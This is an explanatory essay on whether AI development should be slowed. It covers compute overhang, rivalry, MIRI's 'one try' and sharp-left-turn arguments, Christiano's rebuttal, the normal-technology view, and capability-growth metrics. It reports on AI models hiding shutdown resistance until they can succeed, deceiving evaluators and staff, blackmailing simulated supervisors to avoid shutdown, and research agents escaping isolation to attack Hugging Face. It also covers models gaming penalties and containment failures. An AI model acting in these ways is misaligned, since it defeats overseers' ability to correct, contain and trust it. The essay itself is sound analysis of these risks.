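Starting early leaves less time for work that doesn't need powerful models, such as studying the internal workings of small ones. If alignment requires ten years of such work, done in sequence, powerful AI arriving five years sooner would be a disaster even with a slow takeoff. The case for an early start is strongest if nearly all useful research requires models close to the dangerous ones. Amodei's view that research on the weak models of 2023 was nearly worthless would therefore support Altman's case.

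But in that case, the argument for starting early is also an argument for slowing down once those models exist, because the purpose of arriving early is to have more time at that stage. Someone can think that OpenAI was right to start early in 2015 and still want it to slow down in 2026.

Critics doubted that companies would ever slow down. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared Altman's essay to a hypothetical ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Another reason for doubt came in February 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that the extra chips would increase the overhang he had given as a reason to hurry.

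One possible defence is that if the world already builds chips as fast as it can, a takeoff cannot set off a sudden boom in chip-building. But the chips from the earlier boom will still be there when takeoff begins, so this defence works only if the limit on new chips matters more than the large existing supply.

OpenAI has kept building hardware. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on OpenAI's website in September 2026 that the company had sought far more computing power than it first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI now also designs its own chip for running models. Pachocki's reason is coherent, but it is about competitors and doesn't support the idea that building more hardware slows takeoff.

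### The argument from rivals

The argument from rivals is that if a careful developer slows down, a less careful one will take the lead and build the same AI. Trump gave the shortest version in his September reply to Amodei, "whoever wins AI wins". Hadshar and Lieberum included a milder version in their case for starting early. They thought the leading companies of 2023 might be unusually cautious, and that short timelines would make these companies more likely to still be ahead when it mattered.

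How much of its lead a company loses by pausing depends on how quickly it can catch up afterwards. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of a company that is three months ahead and pauses for three months. In one, it resumes at its old speed and has lost its lead. In the other, it can jump to where it would have been without the pause, perhaps because it kept buying chips, and it soon regains its lead. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

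This makes it awkward to argue against a pause by a single company both because the company would fall behind and because it would leap ahead afterward. The bigger the leap, the less ground the company would lose overall. A rival could still do something irreversible while it was in front, such as using its models to start its own takeoff.

In one recent example, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it was still competing, but this is weak evidence about what a year-long pause would do.

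Being ahead also helps safety only if the leader eventually uses its lead to be careful. A company that speeds up whenever a rival gets close never does this, and its own speed makes the rival hurry. And "whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built, since beating a rival achieves very little otherwise.

The argument is strongest against slowing down unilaterally. It is much weaker against an agreement that also binds rivals, which is why Amodei wants one and OpenAI now asks for shared standards. The main difficulty is then whether China would join and whether anyone could check that it complied.

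### What Altman said in November 2026

For most of this period Altman described progress as gradual and manageable. In June 2025 he called it "one smooth curve" (TechRadar, *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*). On 3 September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that "it has all gone quite well so far", but added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable. Later that month he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development.

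On 30 November Altman went further, writing on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He admitted that this was not a natural position for him. He and Brockman explain it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They want limits that can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models.

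He has not withdrawn his 2023 claim. Neither text mentions short timelines or the compute overhang, or suggests that OpenAI started too early. He and Brockman still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and want companies and countries to keep competing. They also do not reject learning from the gradual release of models, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats as a basic principle.

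His view of how to keep takeoff slow has changed. In 2023 he hoped that starting early would help, and he discussed limiting the growth of computing power and the yearly rate of progress. He now also wants to limit how capable AI becomes, regardless of how fast it progresses or how well aligned it is. In 2023 he thought that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. He and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, though this condition doesn't stop them from building AGI.

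The proposal has no numbers yet. Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, as Pachocki had suggested a week earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. In September Pachocki had promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but the company has not said what score would make it do so.

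## The view that no pace is safe without a solution first

Amodei and Altman both expect developers to learn how to make AI safe by building it in stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this won't work at any speed. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and Soares was its president when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The "it" is superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty is slightly more cautious than the book's title, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

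Most AI researchers are less pessimistic. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the median answer in a survey by AI Impacts was about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

### The "one try" argument

If AI keeps improving, a developer will at some point build a system that could defeat humanity if it tried. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on this first "critical" try. The argument has four premises:

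1. Developers can test and correct their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat them.
2. If an AI strong enough to defeat them is misaligned, they won't get a chance to correct it.
3. An AI that can succeed against its makers behaves differently from one that can't, in ways that earlier models do not reveal.
4. Nobody has a theory good enough to predict the difference in advance.

If all four are true, slower progress through the same series of models only postpones the failure. Suppose the seventh generation from now is the first that could win. At three months per generation it arrives in 21 months, and at six months per generation in 42. At the slower pace, developers have twice as long to test the first six generations, but they still can't learn from those tests what the seventh will do.

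The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. The first astronauts to land on the Moon couldn't practise there, and a crash would have killed them. Practice on Earth still helped a great deal, because the same physics applied in both places. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an AI's behaviour changes once it can succeed.

Models could suddenly start resisting shutdown even if capability grows smoothly. For example, five successive generations might all want to keep running, but resist shutdown only if they have at least a 50 percent chance of succeeding. If their chances are 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 percent, testers would see the first four generations accept shutdown and the fifth resist it. The first four would have produced the same test results if they hadn't minded being shut down.

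### The sharp left turn

The models in this example conceal what they want, but *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) describes how good behaviour could also break down in a model that had concealed nothing. Soares expects some AI to eventually become good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and then to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its alignment won't.

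His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which was enough to produce offspring in their environment. Humans later became able to work out how to have as many descendants as possible, but they didn't live by that calculation and invented condoms instead.

Soares thinks abilities carry over better than goals do because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Planning ahead, for example, helps with both chess and chemistry. Nothing comparable leads an AI to adopt its developers' goals, since good planning serves almost any goal. Better planning may even undo earlier training. An AI that has learned to accept shutdown may come to see that it can't finish anything once it is off. Accepting shutdown then conflicts with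 everything else it is trying to do.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in many video games. The AIs follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn, starts trying to avoid shutdown, and deceives the staff when that is useful.

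A sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement. As Soares points out, humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. A waiting period like Amodei's, which keeps a new model from working on its successor, would therefore not rule out a sharp left turn.

Soares considers alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, within human ability but made harder because people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general AI. He is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts, and in a follow-up post he went through current research proposals to explain this judgment. On this account, ten years of the right research could help enormously, but spending that time getting each new model to pass more tests might achieve very little.

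### Häggström's car in the fog

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Amodei's plan for pacing by comparing it to driving in thick fog. The driver can hardly see his own hand and knows only that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. He is driving at 90 km/h, and Häggström says he needs to stop, while Amodei proposes slowing to about 50. Häggström had already described thick fog and a nearby precipice in an April talk, published as *The fog is thick*, and he added the car after Amodei's September essay.

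Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day trial on 30 November. Two days later, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he had been too generous and should have written 85 km/h. He supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks even this may be too high, because the point of no return may come sooner. The delay would also be 84 days only if all progress stopped during each wait, which Anthropic's rule doesn't require.

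The same calculation gives a longer total delay for the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose. Six of those waits would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. So the calculation is a good objection to Anthropic's trial, but a weaker one to the proposed law. The value of the longer wait depends on whether developers could learn something in those months that would still hold for the sixth generation. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

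In the car analogy, slowing down helps only if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop. A car needs roughly 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and roughly 70 metres from 90 km/h, so slowing from 90 to 50 saves a driver who can see 40 metres ahead but not one who can see only one metre. The forum post *Stop AI Now* credits the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with a similar picture and adds that people could stop in time only if they were going very slowly. In AI, visibility corresponds to how much developers can learn about stronger models from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can learn almost nothing this way about the question that matters most.

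### What developers can learn from weaker models

Christiano (2022) disputed this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and he accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He wrote that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures and could use ordinary trial and error on them. He worried more that nothing would force companies to do this work, because they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

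Christiano also doubts that AI will change as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects. Developers keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than making a weak AI brilliant in one step, so they can correct its behaviour along the way. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for this because developers can deliberately shape the training, and he prefers to compare it to animal breeding. He thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness, they would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond that range.

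If Christiano is right, small steps are safer than the large jump that automated research might bring. But small steps don't fully resolve the problem in the example of the four obedient generations, whose chances of success also rose gradually. Christiano replies that researchers can study this sort of deception in advance, for instance by training a weak model to conceal a goal and seeing which tests expose it. He concedes that people die if researchers fail to solve this problem, but if they succeed, they can go on to study the others.

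Contrary to Soares, some researchers claim that alignment carries over to new situations better than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI does on its own and how closely people supervise it. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Soares's view becomes more plausible as AI takes over AI research, because people then supervise less of the work.

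Whether an AI could take over also depends on its surroundings. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. He envisages developers controlling an AI's options as well as its motivations, well enough to make use of its work. A model that could take over with open internet access might have no chance on a sealed, closely watched computer. Good containment would therefore give developers more generations to study before the critical one. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they have good containment now.

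By November 2026, Christiano's advice had moved close to MIRI's. He wants a pause on algorithms that, in Zvi's summary, would last until both alignment and security were ready. He still expects people to learn from the models they have, so he thinks a pause could be productive.

### Misalignment that people can already see

The incidents of 2026 give Christiano's reply some support. OpenAI's agents attacked a company while they were far too weak to take over the world, so misaligned models do not always behave well until they can win. TVW also mentions reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators, and of models in simulations that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. Developers can study all of this behaviour and test remedies on it while they can still recover from mistakes.

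People who want to stop cite the same incidents to support their view. Buck Shlegeris runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In a statement quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), he says that in the last six months AIs have repeatedly taken "crazy actions" that they knew their users and developers didn't want. He gives this as a reason to think that developers don't know how to instil human values. Scher told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

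A good reason for their position is that developers can correct only the misbehaviour they notice. Suppose a model has ten faults and the tests reveal seven. After the developer removes those seven, the model passes every test but still has three faults. Christiano himself observes that some models respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, so training may also turn a visible fault into a hidden one.

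Evidence against the sharp left turn is harder to specify. Soares wrote in 2022 that an AI's ability to answer moral questions well is little evidence either way. In his analogy, chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but a more intelligent chimp would be no more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat only for the sake of reproduction. He thought most of the advance warning had already arrived, so he expected people who were still sceptical to remain so until it was too late, and he admitted that this was inconvenient.

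But if good behaviour in weak models is weak evidence of how models will behave after a sharp left turn, the same should be true of bad behaviour. The incidents are better evidence that developers can't reliably control today's models than that such a turn is coming. That lack of control is still a serious problem for anyone who plans to build much stronger models soon.

Soares said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say in advance which ones. AI has become far more capable since then, so the absence of a turn should be some evidence against his view, but how much is still disputed. Patel reports that when Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November, one of their main disagreements was how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

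### When they would accept further development

Soares wants a method that keeps an AI aligned through the sharp left turn, or that aligns it afterwards. He considers provable guarantees of safety silly, and would follow Yudkowsky in calling an AI "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a very low bar by ordinary standards, but he thinks present methods don't meet it.

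MIRI wants governments to stop dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt such development but let people keep using today's safe applications. Countries would enforce it through legal bans and several kinds of verification. The halt might last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It is also meant to allow time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

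In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, for example, inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres. Speed therefore matters even to people who think slower progress won't make the next model safer, because it affects how long governments have to agree on a halt while they can still enforce one.

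The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, takes a position between MIRI's and Amodei's. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that slowing down could make the risk very small, but only over many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a long slowdown would probably need China's agreement. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

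Häggström thinks a company should stop even if its competitors carry on. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it. Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He thinks survival may then depend on having companies that take alignment seriously, and SURA asks exactly those companies to stop and their concerned employees to quit. In his view, the strategy makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that alignment is almost hopeless without a global pause. Mowshowitz replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

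Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a conditional pause instead. A company would stop its capability research, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. If nobody followed, the company would have lost some time but kept its staff. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

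## The view that adoption, not capability, sets the danger

Amodei, Altman and Soares disagree about how fast AI should advance, but all three fear what a capable enough model could do by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the danger depends much more on what people let AI do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

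Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoff. They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, so they don't answer possible objections point by point.

### Why they expect slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, and argues that each happens at its own speed. Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example from programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Organisations, laws and norms then have to change before society gets the full effect, which the paper predicts will take decades.

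A new model can therefore do well on tests long before it changes how people work. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A law firm has to find out how often the model makes up a case, and decide who checks its work and who is liable when a mistake reaches a judge.

He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that nobody seems to have explained this by identifying a skill at which radiologists beat AI. If he is right, the profession survived for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

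Slow adoption can also hold back invention. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra sums up Narayanan's reasoning. Developers have to test a self-driving car on real roads to find the failures they need to learn from. They have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the 20-year development of the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company.

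On this view, faster progress in AI models has a limited effect on the world. Suppose a hospital needs five years to approve a diagnostic model, train its staff and agree on who is liable for errors. If AI companies release a new model every six months instead of every year, the hospital still needs about five years. The models would be dangerous sooner only if people gave them important work sooner.

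### How adoption makes AI safer

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, so they look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that assumption, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation, which help determine how much power a model gets.

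For example, a model that can write payment instructions has no power over a bank's money until the bank connects it to the payment system. The bank might first let it prepare small payments that an employee approves. After a year of seeing what goes wrong, the bank might raise the payment limit or add a second check. Safety then improves along with adoption, and the bank never has to trust a model with everything at once.

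*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 post by Narayanan and Kapoor, is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, there is no single danger threshold like the one that worries Amodei, and no first critical try like the one that worries Yudkowsky. The same model could be harmless in one company and dangerous in another that gave it more access.

Their argument about deliberate misuse is different. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs but not their view of misuse. A criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce before using a model to break into a computer. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb an attack.

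They would therefore invest in resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, rather than try to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work at least partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. Narayanan adds in his slides that trying to stop AI from spreading makes the eventual shock more sudden.

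The May post also sets a high bar for what it calls extraordinary government intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Amodei's proposed waiting period would meet the first criterion. But a legislature would have to pass it, and when the worry is misalignment, it restricts the companies whose models misbehave. So the post's objection applies less to his plan than to an emergency order that keeps a product off the market because criminals might misuse it.

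They also see some value in giving defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities, and write that companies could do this by testing models before release. This argument is a small part of the case for slowing down, and it holds even if organisations adopt AI very slowly.

### What the adoption figures show

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about March 2031. Adoption may well speed up, as it often does once a technology becomes familiar, but so far it has been much slower than the release of new models.

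The share of firms using AI doesn't measure how much of their work they do with it. Narayanan's slides give an earlier estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both figures assume that AI makes people about 25 percent more productive while they use it, so the overall gain is small mainly because they used it so little.

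Programming is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because programmers have taken up AI quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that coding activity had risen far more than software releases. That fits the idea that work other than writing code limits how much software gets finished, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works, and maintain it. Much of the extra code may also have been worth little.

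These figures support the forecast that AI will change the economy slowly. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because an average across firms can't show what happens at the few companies that build the most capable models. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* also argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China could remove some of the obstacles to adoption.

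### LeCun's view

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similarly calm conclusion, but his argument is about capability. He claims that language models can't reach human level. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would hold even if models became far more capable, and someone can accept either view without the other.

If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different design, today's rapid progress is not leading towards the most dangerous systems, and slowing it would gain little. But years of safe experience with language models would also be less reassuring, because they may teach developers less about the system that replaces them. Amodei, by contrast, thinks today's models are worth an extra year or two of study because he expects the dangerous ones to resemble them.

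LeCun also has reasons to expect AI to be safe even if language models keep improving. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs them from his interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He argues that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures. He also thinks no company or country will gain a lasting, decisive advantage, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

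The last of these fits Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that lead could be decisive if takeoff also lasts only a few months. LeCun's reassurance therefore depends on progress being gradual and on people surviving the first failures long enough to build the countermeasures.

According to TVW, LeCun has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He is more afraid of centralised control of AI, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through it. Narayanan similarly worries that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and leave society less resilient. On both views, a rule that lets only a few approved companies build advanced AI could create the concentration of power they fear most.

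### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, asks what would have to happen for a superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the process into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
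2. It already has the knowledge it needs.
3. If it doesn't, it can get that knowledge quickly.
4. It can quickly turn the knowledge into control over something that matters, such as a power grid.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
6. The AI, or someone using it, quickly puts them to that use.

The third condition matters only if the second fails, so five things have to go wrong. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. They probably aren't independent, though, because an AI clever enough to find the knowledge quickly is also more likely to find a way to gain control. This makes the combined chance higher than multiplying them would give.

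Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the AI needs to invent something physical, such as a new weapon. The AI could think of experiments very quickly but would still have to wait for the results. He compares the AI to Archimedes, who was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity without centuries of further observations.

He illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent tests ideas one at a time. The agent picks the best available idea with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are worth testing, its chance of picking one of them is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. When one idea in ten is worth testing, an agent with *b* = 0.9 picks one 91 percent of the time and an agent with *b* = 0.1 does so 19 percent of the time, so the more capable agent is 4.8 times as fast. As ideas worth testing become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or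 nine.

A test takes the cleverer agent as long as it takes an ordinary one. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed about as long as nine tests in a row to finish, whether the tests were digital or physical. That is about a working day if each test takes an hour, or nine months if each takes a month. When Luuk added compulsory approvals to the digital version, the cleverer agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the approvals took up most of its time.

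The nine-fold limit comes from the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents, and with a weaker starting agent the limit is 100-fold or 1,000-fold. The simulation also assumes that a cleverer agent can't find a quicker test. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems, and that it leaves out competition between developers and the reuse of earlier discoveries.

He also concedes that his argument largely doesn't apply to purely digital attacks, since an AI can try thousands of ways into a computer system without waiting for a laboratory. His solution would be to put physical steps back into important systems. For example, a power company could require two people with physical keys to approve a dangerous command. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit a model's power without limiting its capability.

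Luuk's six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but one could happen in other ways. He notes that an AI with ordinary intelligence could do enormous harm if somebody gave it enough control and good instructions, so preventing superintelligence would not remove that risk.

### Harm before anyone adopts the model

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a model can do harm while it is still inside the company that builds it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI used. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models from the internet, but they got around the controls and obtained power that nobody had decided to give them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that power comes only with adoption.

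An AI company can also start using a new model on its own code the day training ends, unless it has chosen to wait, whereas a hospital may need years to change how it works. If a takeoff depends mostly on AI research, slow adoption in the rest of the economy does little to delay it.

Second Thoughts traces the disagreement to whether AI can advance mostly inside a lab. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from people using AI in the world, and Narayanan argues that models have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing. AI research may be an exception, because much of the feedback is available inside the lab, where researchers can check whether a program runs or a new training method raises a score. But a lab can't easily score whether a model would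 run a hospital well, so rapid progress in AI research need not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere.

Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues made a related concession in May. Google had claimed that its agents built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They replied that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the code nor the logs, but they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. An AI would need that kind of ability to do serious damage before its developers noticed.

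Defenders of the normal view can reasonably call the July attack a security failure with familiar remedies. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, and the models exploited weaknesses in their shared infrastructure. A company could give each agent its own sealed machine and only the permissions it needs, and have someone outside the team approve any connection to the internet. The attack also did little damage, so it doesn't prove that a model in a test environment can cause a catastrophe.

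This answer works if developers can make such controls hold against much stronger models. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that its progress has strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also calls technical progress on alignment urgent. The July attack gives these critics some support, because the controls that failed belonged to a leading AI company that was testing its models' hacking skills and had good reason to expect escape attempts.

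Normal safety work also depends on investigating accidents and sharing the results. About two weeks after the attack, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted OpenAI to share far more details so that others could learn from it "rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its account on 26 August. If companies train new models every month or two, a report that takes six weeks may arrive after the next model has finished training. So even safety that comes from institutions can depend on how fast developers move.

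### The time between advanced AI and a changed world

Some people who seem to disagree about the danger of AI today disagree instead about what will happen after it becomes much more capable. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of catastrophe expect no takeoff. They think automated science might speed up research only modestly, or merely keep progress from slowing down.

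She measures takeoff by how many years of ordinary technical progress fit into one calendar year. Two people could agree that AI will automate science in 2028, but one might expect it to produce 100 years of progress a year and the other 1.5. Under the first forecast, a country with a six-month lead in AI would be 50 years ahead in weapons, while under the second it would be nine months ahead. The two people could therefore agree about every model that exists now and still disagree about whether an AI could overpower humanity in 2029.

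They would also disagree about slowing down. Cotra argues that it would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Someone who expects nearly ordinary progress would see little to absorb, and might reasonably object that a delay would postpone better medicines.

Koçak and her colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of arguments. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the basic disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled another one. About 40 percent of these disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and 11 percent were about values. Only 19 percent were about current facts, although such facts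 made up 39 percent of the premises.

One of their pairs is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from that one. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

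The study is limited as evidence because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and because Koçak and colleagues also used language models to identify which disagreements were basic. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and neither had reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also do not judge who is right. Their results still suggest that agreement about how harmless present models are would leave most of the dispute about existential risk unresolved.

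## Whether capability grows exponentially, and what that does to the time available

If slower progress makes AI safer, it does so by giving developers more months with models that can't yet cause a catastrophe. The number of months depends on how far current models are from being able to cause one and how fast capability is growing. Nobody knows the distance, but METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index are two widely used ways to estimate the speed.

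### How the two measures work

METR starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The length of a task is the average (more exactly, the geometric mean) of the times of the people who succeed. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, no matter how long the model itself takes.

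Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it revised its tasks, and METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, up from threefold a year before 2024.

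Epoch's index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. It treats each model as having a capability C and each benchmark as having a difficulty D, and it predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together.

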